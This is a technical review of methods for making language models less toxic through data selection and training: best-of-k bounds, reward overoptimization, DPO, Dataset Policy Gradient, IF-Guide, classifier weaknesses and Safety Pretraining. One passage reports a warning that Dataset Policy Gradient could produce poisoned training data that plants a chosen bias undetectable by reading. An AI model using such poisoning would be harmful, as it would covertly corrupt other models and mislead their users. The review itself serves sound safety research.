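There is a general limit on what $k$ candidates can do, and it applies to any score. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi$ is the distribution of the teacher's answers to a prompt and $\pi^{(k)}$ is the distribution of the answers that survive selection, then

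$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(k)}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{(k)}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi^{(k)}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats, and zero means that selection changed nothing. At 1 nat, a typical surviving answer is about 2.7 times as likely as it was before selection.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for independent draws

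$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(k)}\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\ln k-\frac{k-1}{k}$$

The formula comes from thinking about ranks instead of texts. Line up all the answers the teacher could give, from worst score to best, and let $u$ be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of $k$ answers lies below $u$ only if all $k$ do, which has probability $u^k$, so its density is $ku^{k-1}$. The divergence of that density from the flat one is

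$$\int_0^1 ku^{k-1}\ln\!\left(ku^{k-1}\right)du=\ln k+(k-1)\int_0^1 ku^{k-1}\ln u\,du=\ln k-\frac{k-1}{k}$$

because the last integral equals $-1/k$.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two possible answers, each with probability ½. Selection can at most pick the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates one draws. The formula already gives 1.40 nats at $k = 10$. The gap is small when the teacher rarely gives the same answer twice, and large for prompts with one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France.

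A rougher argument works even when the candidates are correlated or come from different teachers. The selected answer is one of the $k$ in the pool, so selection can make any answer at most $k$ times as likely as it is in an average draw from that pool. If teachers produce a certain kind of calm reply once in 1,000 draws, selecting the best of ten can raise that to at most once in 100.

| $k$ | Largest possible KL divergence, in nats | Highest win rate against a single draw |
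|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 25 | 2.26 | 96% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |

The last column shows how often the selected answer outscores one fresh random answer. Beirami and colleagues proved that this rate can't exceed $k/(k+1)$. Intuitively, the fresh answer is one of $k+1$ draws from the same teacher, so without ties it has a one in $k+1$ chance of being the best.

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 candidates to 25 requires two and a half times as much generation and raises the win rate by at most five percentage points. Each doubling of $k$ adds slightly less than 0.69 nats to the bound on divergence. A small divergence is useful to a developer because the selected answers still resemble the teacher's normal writing, so training on them is less likely to disturb other abilities. For the same reason, a developer who wants behavior far from anything the teachers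 do should change the teachers or the prompts before generating more candidates.

Another option is to keep drawing answers until one passes a threshold. If a share $w$ of the teacher's answers pass, this takes $1/w$ draws on average, so an easy prompt might need two and a difficult one ten. Beirami and colleagues found that this method raises scores less per nat than taking the best of a fixed number of answers, but more for the same amount of computation. That seems a good trade for safety data, where the difficult prompts need the extra draws.

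These bounds apply to the training data but not to the student model. If the student starts from a different model than the teacher, its outputs already differ from the teacher's before training. Training can also change the student's answers to prompts outside the training data, as the unplanned rises in toxicity showed.

### Selecting with an imperfect score

Selection favors whatever scores well, including answers that the classifier has scored wrongly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this matters. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, selected answers with the small models, and checked the results against the large one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

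$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model. The true score climbs at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and then falls, even though the small model's own scores keep rising. The researchers fitted the curve on up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

With 25 candidates or fewer, $d$ is at most about 1.5, so targeted sampling normally stays near the start of such a curve. But even there, part of the apparent gain is luck. If the classifier's errors are independent of the true toxicity and both follow a bell curve, the real share of the gain is

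$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the candidates' true toxicity has a variance of 0.03 and the classifier's errors have a variance of 0.01, then 75% of the improvement is real. If the candidates are near-copies with a true variance of only 0.005, the real share falls to a third. A varied pool therefore helps both by containing better answers and by making them easier to distinguish from classifier mistakes.

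### Reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO

Targeted sampling is a variant of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Lambert calls "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" of its kind. Meta used rejection sampling for Llama 2's chat models. In the usual version, the model being trained generates candidate answers and a reward model scores them. The reward model is a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Shimabucoro and colleagues replaced the reward model with an explicit measure and allowed the candidates to come from several teacher models.

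A reward model can score qualities that no formula captures, such as whether a reply is tactful, but training it takes many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A developer can use a toxicity classifier without collecting labels only because someone else has already collected them.

Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle throughout training, and each new set of answers comes from the newly adjusted model. A popular version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The common objective balances the score $r$ against distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

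$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Its exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Picking the best of many candidates comes close to this solution. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two converge in a simplified setting, and Beirami and colleagues found that they have almost the same trade-off between win rate and divergence in small examples. Reinforcement learning therefore adds little when the developer wants only a modest shift.

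Reinforcement learning adds much more when the shift is large, because each step builds on the last. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, it typically reached about 10 nats of divergence on tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall. Matching that by selection would take about 60,000 candidates per prompt. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement but peaked at a higher true score.

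Targeted sampling and reinforcement learning both work with non-differentiable scores, and researchers have long used reinforcement learning to maximise translation metrics. This weakens a common argument for targeted sampling, which Shimabucoro and colleagues stress, that it can use such scores. Its practical advantages are that it needs less compute and memory and trains more stably. Reinforcement learning has to generate text throughout training and usually keeps a reward model and a copy of the original model in memory. It also lowers the probability of bad answers, which can make training unstable because a log-probability can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that if the developer removes the bad examples, the objective has a ceiling and training stays stable.

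Researchers disagree about how much of reinforcement learning is just filtering. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) cites work arguing that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO amounts to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples, and that such fine-tuning performs about as well as GRPO. But this fine-tuning draws new samples from the current model in every round and learns from bad answers as well as good ones. One round of targeted sampling does neither, so the result doesn't apply to it.

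DPO can use the same pool of candidates as targeted sampling, with the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. This uses an answer that targeted sampling would discard, without generating any more. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), methods of this type usually process a fixed dataset in batches, much like SFT.

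| Method | What the developer needs | Who writes the answers, and when | Learns from bad answers? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sampling | Any function that ranks finished answers | Any models, before training | No | The best answer in each pool |
| Rejection sampling with a reward model | A reward model and the human comparisons behind it | Usually the model in training, in one or more rounds | No | The pool and the reward model's errors |
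| DPO | A better and a worse answer to each prompt | Any models, usually before training | Yes | The quality and contrast of the pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | A score for every new answer | The model in training, throughout | Yes | Errors in the score, which matter more as training continues |

Selection is a sensible first method to try for reducing toxicity when the teacher models can already produce decent answers to most of the prompts. If they can't, the developer needs a method that changes what the teachers generate.

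### Training the generator

All these methods score an answer by looking only at the answer itself, but a developer wants to know how training on it will affect the student model. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, a Stanford study from April (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), introduces a method that addresses this, called Dataset Policy Gradient. It trains the generator to write text that gives a target model a chosen property when that model is trained on it.

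The obvious approach would be to generate a whole dataset, train the target on it, measure the property, and reward the generator. That yields a single reward per training run, which is far too expensive. The Stanford method gets a reward for every text from the same run:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts.
2. A copy of the target model trains on them, with a weight $w_i$ on each text. All weights equal 1, so they don't affect the training.
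3. The program measures the chosen property of the trained target, $\Phi$.
4. It works backwards through the whole training run to find how $\Phi$ would have changed if text $i$ had counted slightly more.
5. That number is the text's reward, and GRPO updates the generator.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{A}(w,D)$ as the model that results from training on dataset $D$ with weights $w$,

$$r_i=\left.\frac{\partial\,\Phi(\mathcal{A}(w,D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

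If raising a text's weight from 1 to 1.01 would raise $\Phi$ by 0.0002, the text's reward is about 0.02. Computing this reward is a form of data attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to individual training examples. Exact attribution used to be impractical because the simplest approach saves a checkpoint of the model after every training step. As *GUILD* (2026) explains, newer techniques store only a few of these checkpoints, which keeps memory use manageable.

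Here $\Phi$ must be differentiable, unlike the score in targeted sampling, so a Perspective score wouldn't work directly. A developer could probably use the probability that the target assigns to a fixed set of polite replies, although the study didn't test any property related to toxicity or safety.

Thrush and colleagues proved that these rewards approximate the ideal ones when batches are large and training steps are small. Their proof assumes a simple training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, and a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, which language models don't have. The method worked reliably only with a different algorithm, Adam, so the experiments are better evidence that it works than the proof is.

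In every experiment, the generator was a small Llama model with instructions to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. The goals were deliberately odd:

- **A QR code.** After training on the paraphrases, the changes in a 21-by-21 corner of GPT-2's output weights formed a scannable code if one marked increases and decreases in different colors. The generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases for each of its 200 updates, or nearly 20 million in total. The researchers ran this experiment once.
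- **The number 67.** A smaller version drew a 6-by-7 image in the weights. One run came close, and a second one with different articles got every pixel right.
- **Smaller weights.** The generator learned to reduce the overall size of the same weight matrix, though only slightly.
- **Another language.** The target had to predict text in German, Spanish, French or Italian better. The generator switched to the right language, although its instructions and all the articles were in English.
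- **A random identifier.** The target had to predict one particular string of 32 characters, and the generator learned to write it.

The identifier is the clearest example of how this differs from selection. There are about $3\times10^{38}$ such strings, so no realistic pool of candidates would have contained the right one. The generator could produce it because each update made the next batch slightly more useful.

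In one run of the language experiment, the reward was only the probability that a language classifier gave to Spanish. The generator ended up repeating a few words around the Spanish for "in the year". The classifier labelled this as Spanish, but after Llama trained on 10 million tokens of it, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) on a Spanish test rose from 204 to 368. After the same amount of text from the Dataset Policy Gradient generator, it fell to 31. A developer who optimises hard against a toxicity classifier could likewise end up with text that scores perfectly but is useless for training. Selecting from a small pool of normal answers carries much less of this risk.

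Some of the effects could not be detected by reading the text. The paraphrases that produced the image of a 67 read like ordinary, rather careless summaries of Wikipedia articles, although the generator that shrank the weights was writing gibberish by the end. In one unplanned case, with stochastic gradient descent, the generator never switched to Spanish, but training on its output still lowered perplexity on the Spanish test from 204 to 54. Some of that drop may be due to style, because the test consists of story passages and the generator that did switch to Spanish had started writing stories first.

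In the subliminal learning experiments, hidden traits passed most easily between models with the same starting point. The image in GPT-2's weights didn't depend on a shared starting point, because the generator was a Llama model. Training the generator did require full access to the target's parameters and a great deal of computation, even though the models were tiny by current standards. But the text may not have to be optimised for the exact model that trains on it, since paraphrases optimised for one version of Llama 3.2 also improved the foreign-language scores of another. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the method to write poisoned training data that gives a model a chosen bias, and the 67 experiment suggests that checking such data by reading it would not be enough.

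## How much does targeted sampling reduce toxic output?

Keeping the least toxic candidate lowered the students' expected maximum toxicity (EMT) by 29% to 40% in the main test of selection against toxicity. Shimabucoro and colleagues trained LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral on the selected completions described above, then tested them on the 300 highly toxic prompts. The table gives EMT on a scale of 0 to 100, with random selection as the control.

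| Student | Candidates per prompt | Before | Random selection | Least toxic selected | Change from before | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | Ten from LLaMa2-7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 | −21.0 | −17.4 |
| LLaMa2-7B | One from each of five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 | −29.0 | −27.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Ten from LLaMa2-7B | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 | −22.0 | −27.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | One from each of five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 | −22.7 | −30.1 |

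The paper's headline decrease of "up to 40%" is the relative drop for LLaMa2-7B with five teachers, whose EMT fell by 29 points from 71.7. Elsewhere the paper gives the same drop as 29%, so the two figures are easy to mistake for separate results.

Random selection is a fairer baseline than the model's toxicity before training. Training on randomly chosen completions made Mixtral 5 to 7 points more toxic, and training on unselected answers to everyday instructions had a similar effect. Targeted sampling had to offset that increase before it could bring toxicity below its starting level, so the before-and-after figures understate its effect on Mixtral.

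For LLaMa2-7B, five candidates from different models worked 8 points better than ten from one model. Beam search tends to produce near-copies, so the ten candidates probably offered less variety than the five. But the five-model pool also included stronger teachers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. For Mixtral, the two pools gave almost the same result.

The main effect is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test prompts. EMT is an average of 300 scores between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of such scores can't be much above 0.5. The standard error is then at most about $0.5/\sqrt{300}$, or 2.9 points. Differences of 17 to 30 points are far larger than that, but the 0.7-point difference between Mixtral's two pools could be chance. This bound doesn't cover random variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure for each condition.

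An EMT of 42.7 also doesn't show how often the student still writes something toxic. If a share $q$ of the prompts gets at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more, the average worst score is at least $0.5q$, so with an average of 0.427, $q$ could be anything from zero to 85%. The results for the targeted students don't include this share, which is called toxicity probability. In studies that report both measures, such as Gehman and colleagues' test of filtered GPT-2, EMT and toxicity probability are usually close in this range. A reasonable guess is that around 40% of the prompts still led to at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts.

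### Length and vocabulary

The same study used selection to make answers longer and their vocabulary more varied. These experiments used the Alpaca instructions.

| Student | Candidates | Length in tokens: before, random, selected | MTLD: before, random, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | One model | 196, 184, 211 | 56.4, 63.1, 72.9 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Five models | 196, 344, 326 | 56.4, 53.8, 60.9 |
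| Mixtral-8x7B | One model | 148, 290, 313 | 55.5, 67.7, 79.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Five models | 148, 303, 321 | 55.5, 55.9, 64.2 |

The paper's headline gains, 116% in length and 43% in lexical diversity, both come from Mixtral. Selection explains little of the gain in length. Mixtral's answers grew by 173 tokens when it trained on the longest candidates and by 155 when it trained on random ones, the control. About half of the gain in lexical diversity also appeared in the control.

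The toxicity result is the strongest of the three because random selection either barely lowered toxicity or raised it. Even in the weakest case, LLaMa2-7B with one teacher, targeted selection accounts for 17.4 points of the 21-point reduction.

The effect of the number of candidates on the toxicity result is unknown. The comparison of pools of 5, 10 and 25 candidates described earlier measured only length and vocabulary. Larger pools affected these two differently, so neither reliably predicts how pool size would affect toxicity.

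### What the experiment leaves out

Both student models date from the 2023–2024 generation. The training and test prompts also came from the same collection, RealToxicityPrompts. No prompt was in both sets, but the models were trained and tested on the same kind of toxic half-sentence. The result shows that they learned to continue such sentences more mildly, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an angry customer or a request for an insulting poem.

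The researchers checked general ability with seven reasoning tests. After the toxicity training, LLaMa2-7B's average score stayed within 0.3 points of its starting value, while Mixtral's fell by 1.5 points with five teachers and 2.8 with one. The researchers acknowledge that selecting for one trait may have shifted others that they didn't monitor. This gap matters because their own earlier tests showed toxicity and social bias moving in opposite directions. They also don't report how often the trained students refused to continue a text, and refusals also lower the toxicity score.

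### One classifier as both selector and judge

According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers chose the training data by scoring every candidate with Perspective API and keeping the lowest. They also measured EMT with Perspective API, so they used the same classifier to select the data and evaluate the result.

To see why this matters, split the classifier's score for a text $y$ into three parts:

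$$s(y)=t(y)+b(y)+\varepsilon(y)$$

Here $t$ is the toxicity that careful readers would find, $b$ is a systematic error that affects all texts of a certain kind, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Selection favors texts in which any of the three is low. A student can't learn the random part, because it has no pattern. But it can learn the systematic part, since that goes with recognisable features of the writing. If the same classifier grades the student, the measured change is roughly

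$$\Delta s\approx\Delta t+\Delta b$$

and nothing in the result separates the two terms. A second classifier with unrelated errors would mostly register $\Delta t$.

Suppose one candidate is an open insult that readers and the classifier both rate 0.8 for toxicity. Another expresses the same contempt without a rude word, and readers rate it 0.6 but the classifier rates it 0.2. Selection keeps the second. If a student learns to write this way, its toxicity score will fall by 0.6 according to the classifier but only 0.2 according to readers.

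Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. The API also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation omits, so a long answer that became abusive only after that point would get a low toxicity score.

*Optimus* (2025) describes a related failure. Its method counters toxic examples in fine-tuning data by using a toxicity classifier's labels to add corrective examples. If the classifier is biased, the model could still be toxic after training on the corrected data, so the method needs a further round of DPO.

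The 29-point drop is still at least partly real, because a classifier that is right most of the time will mostly select milder text. But the drop is best read as an upper estimate, and running a second classifier over the same outputs would have been an easy check.

### How good a measuring tool was Perspective API?

Much of the field depends on this classifier. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data.

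The worst problem for comparisons over time is that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring the 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, changed their ranking. Shimabucoro and colleagues used the rescored prompts, so their EMT figures aren't comparable with those Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. Comparisons within the study by Shimabucoro and colleagues are safer if the service didn't change during the study, which outsiders couldn't check.

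Researchers also claimed more than Perspective could support. Some set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured toxicity without mentioning the difference. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective scores agreed poorly with human judgements of incivility. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

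Even the definition of "toxicity" was inconsistent. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled the training data were told that either condition was enough. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away, since one study found that people spent less time on their social media feeds after toxic posts were removed.

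Researchers could also measure disparities but not explain them. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that the service rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues argue that nobody outside Jigsaw can trace such gaps to a cause, because the company never documented who labelled the data or how. The same lack of documentation keeps outsiders from explaining why the service over-flags minority dialects.

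These criticisms partly reflect how much Jigsaw disclosed about Perspective, including model descriptions, training data and its own findings of bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed tools that nobody can inspect. In realistic tests of hate speech detection, Perspective did poorly, though better than academic models.

### What replaces it?

Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. After it closes, nobody will be able to repeat the original data selection or score new student models on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective on existing text, but they won't have Perspective scores for a retrained model's new completions.

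There is no single successor. The main candidates have different weaknesses:

- Detoxify is an open classifier that researchers can download and keep unchanged. It learned from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent.
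- OpenAI's moderation service is free and uses thirteen fixed categories of harm. OpenAI can change the model behind it at any time, which is how the trouble with Perspective began.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable language models that judge text against a written policy. A developer can state exactly what counts as harmful, but two developers with different policies will get different results from the same model.

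Hartmann and colleagues checked the available classifiers against a list of requirements but ran no new accuracy tests. They conclude that none of them both has a fixed, citable version and clearly defines what it measures and where that definition stops applying.

Toxicity benchmarks often use labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. High accuracy on such a benchmark would show that Detoxify has learned Jigsaw's labels, but not that those labels match what readers find abusive.

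General-purpose chat models can also serve as the toxicity classifier, but their accuracy varies widely. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) asked nine models to detect toxic sentences in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written text about social groups. Llama-2-7b-chat wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless sentences, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly flagged 1.1% and missed none of the toxic ones. The test covers only one style of text, so a developer would still need human ratings of the outputs the classifier will judge.

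Until something better exists, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and carefully calibrated scores. Anyone who uses a language model as the judge should publish its instructions and settings.

### Choosing text by its effect on the model

Like Dataset Policy Gradient, some newer methods for reducing toxicity judge a text by what training on it would do to the model.

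Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, presented one such method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. IF-Guide looks for the parts of the training data that make a model toxic and penalises the model for learning them. It uses influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would change the model's output. For ordinary pretraining text, it works as follows:

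1. Take about 10,000 toxic prompt–completion pairs and a set of harmless ones from RealToxicityPrompts, with Detoxify deciding which is which.
2. Compute the average direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the toxic completions more likely, $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$, and the same for the harmless ones, $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$.
3. Give each token $x_{ij}$ in the training data the score below, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss on that token and $\tilde H$ is an approximation to the loss's matrix of second derivatives.

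$$S_{ij}=(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}\tilde H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{ij};\theta)$$

4. Mark the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors, starting with the documents that contain most of them, up to 2% of all tokens.
5. Train the model to predict the unmarked tokens and to avoid predicting the marked ones.

Subtracting the harmless direction matters because punctuation and words like "the" otherwise get high scores. In symbols, if $T_i$ is the set of marked tokens in document $i$, the program minimises

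$$-\sum_{j\notin T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})$$

with $\lambda=1$. The first sum is ordinary training, and the second lowers the probability of the marked tokens.

Simply deleting influential text worked badly. In a first experiment with plain influence functions, removing up to 10% of the training data lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the data lowered toxicity by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting text.

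The full method, IF-Guide, did much better. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open research model, from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. Its EMT was 0.585 without any countermeasure and 0.118 with IF-Guide. On toxic prompts alone, EMT fell from 0.811 to 0.160. But perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, and accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 51% to 46%. When the researchers instead applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, EMT fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

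IF-Guide's 80% reduction is about twice the best result from targeted sampling, but the two figures come from different models, prompts and classifiers, and nobody has compared the methods directly. The methods also suit different developers, because targeted sampling needs only finished text and a way to rank it, while IF-Guide needs the original training data or a substitute, the model's parameters, and a lot of computation. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one data-center GPU, although a smaller stand-in model and other shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours.

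IF-Guide shares two weaknesses with the active inheritance experiment. Its reference examples and main test both come from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify both selects the references and scores the model's output. But Coalson and colleagues also ran a second classifier, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, on the same outputs. The table compares the reductions in EMT for Pythia-1B measured by each classifier. It includes reward-augmented decoding (RAD), in which a separate scoring model steers the language model's choice of words during generation.

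| Method | Does it use Detoxify? | Reduction by Detoxify | Reduction by ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents with banned words | No | 22% | 18% |
| Removing documents that Detoxify flags | Yes | 36% | 26% |
| DPO on human preferences | No | 25% | 27% |
| RAD | No | 72% | 48% |
| IF-Guide | Yes | 80% | 55% |

The measured effect of both methods that rely on Detoxify is roughly 30% smaller under ToxiGen-RoBERTa, while DPO on human preferences shows no similar drop. This would make sense if evaluating a method with the classifier it relies on inflates its results. But RAD's effect shrinks just as much, and RAD doesn't use Detoxify, so some of the gap must have another cause. ToxiGen-RoBERTa specialises in stereotypes and veiled insults, which may be harder to remove than swearing.

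If the same discount applied to targeted sampling, its best result would fall from a 40% reduction to about 28%, which would still be useful. But the discount comes from small models and a different classifier, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the 40% figure may be inflated.

Another method generates new text with the desired effect on the student. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then generated text that the original model finds likely and the toxic copy finds unlikely, using the score

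$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)\approx-(\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta_{\text{base}})^{\top}\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The approximation on the right holds when the two models differ only slightly. It implies that a training step on a high-scoring text moves the model away from the toxic copy. Training LLaMa2-7B on this text lowered its EMT on ToxiGen prompts from 0.57 to 0.32, even though a much smaller and older model generated the text.

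Detoxify gave the specially generated text an average toxicity score of 0.003, barely below the 0.008 for ordinary GPT-2 samples. Yet training LLaMa2-7B on the ordinary samples left its EMT almost unchanged, at 0.56. A classifier that ranks finished texts would barely separate the two datasets, so a low toxicity score is a poor guide to how strongly a text will detoxify a model trained on it. The learning rate also matters. At one-fifth of the original rate, the specially generated text lowered EMT only to 0.54.

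### Does it work on newer models?

No direct replication of the toxicity experiment on newer models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a small study, Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions. Using an open toxicity classifier, they picked the least toxic reply to each comment as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%.

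The test used 100 prompts and a single training run. With so few prompts, the difference of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 5 points, so the reduction is probably real but its size is uncertain. The same classifier again selected the data and scored the result.

Wehner and Fritz also tried selecting with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations instead of its text. The toxic share fell to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. These results are slightly worse than the 11%, as expected when selection and grading use different tools, but the differences are within the noise. The probes were trained on the text classifier's labels, so they are not an independent check.

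The researchers used a version of Gemma without safety training because the standard chat version hardly ever gave toxic replies. Targeted sampling may therefore be less useful to developers whose models already give few toxic replies to ordinary prompts. But when Zhang, Jiang and Zou prompted four chat models with ToxiGen sentences, between 34% and 40% of the outputs scored as toxic.

Their study also gives some evidence from a setup in which different models select the training data and grade the results. Each model found and rewrote toxic passages in its own output, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the rewritten versions. Perspective API was used only for grading. The share of toxic outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also compared their method with an older one that does use Perspective to build its training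 data. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the older method reduced the toxic share from 26.8% to 14.4%, and theirs reduced it to 11.4%. So large reductions are possible without using the grading classifier to build the training data, at least when that data contains rewritten answers as well as rejected ones.

Selection added almost nothing in one recent experiment. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hateful text, then trained GPT-2 XL on the rewrites. The trained model had an EMT of 0.48 with one rewrite per text and 0.47 with the best of three. With a decoding method that suppresses toxic words during rewriting, the figures were 0.27 and 0.29, respectively.

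The set-up explains much of this, because there were only three candidates to choose from and half of the selection score rewarded similarity to the original hateful text, which works against picking the mildest version. Changing how the model wrote the candidates lowered EMT by about 20 points, far more than choosing among them did.

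## Can harmful text be rewritten before a model learns from it?

By the time a model is fine-tuned on selected answers, it has already been pretrained on a great deal of abusive and dangerous writing. Later training tends to suppress the resulting behavior without removing it, so further fine-tuning can bring it back. Some researchers have therefore changed the pretraining text itself.

Developers usually remove harmful text rather than rewrite it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam filtered sexual content out of its pretraining text, deleted sensitive personal information, and plan more specific filters for individual harms. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to rewrite harmful web pages as text that keeps the facts and explains the harm, which they call recontextualisation.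 Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and uses the design and most of the training recipe of SmolLM2, a small open model. Like nearly all the models in this line of work, SafeLM is very small by current standards.

### How Safety Pretraining works

The first step is to score each page for safety from 0 to 5, based on the worst thing on it. A page that suits any audience scores 0. Mild swearing scores 1, medical or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and stereotypes or moderate violence score 3. Slurs and extremist views score 4, and threats or instructions for crimes score 5.

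GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages, and the researchers used those scores to build and check cheaper classifiers. Two of these then scored the full collection, and each page got the higher of the two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful pages but also produces more false alarms. Some of the models the researchers rejected made strange mistakes. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave an article about motorised sunglasses a score of 4 because of "potential radiation exposure".

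Llama-3.1-8B was better at rewriting. It produced about 100 billion tokens of recontextualised text, using prompts for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation between a parent and child. The prompts required it to keep every main idea, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe even out of context. Early prompts for a summary with a disclaimer lost too much detail. Prompts for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students worked much better.

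One original page was a picture archive's entry for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how racism led to them. The excerpt printed in the paper doesn't mention the city or the year, so keeping every fact is probably harder than it seems from the prompts.

For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers also generated dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request based on the page. The other declines politely, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. The speakers have varied names and roles, so the model doesn't learn to associate refusal only with an "assistant". Llama then turned these dialogues into what Maini and colleagues call moral education, articles that discuss the ethical point involved in the style of educational websites.

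Mistakenly rewriting a harmless page does less damage than removing it, because a page scored 1 to 3 survives in rewritten form. But a harmless page scored 4 or 5 could become a training example that teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

In the last step, a program tags each unsafe passage by inserting copies of a special warning token at random positions. The copies amount to 5% of the passage's length. Safe passages never contain the token. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so the probability it assigns to the token can serve as a running estimate of how unsafe the text has become.

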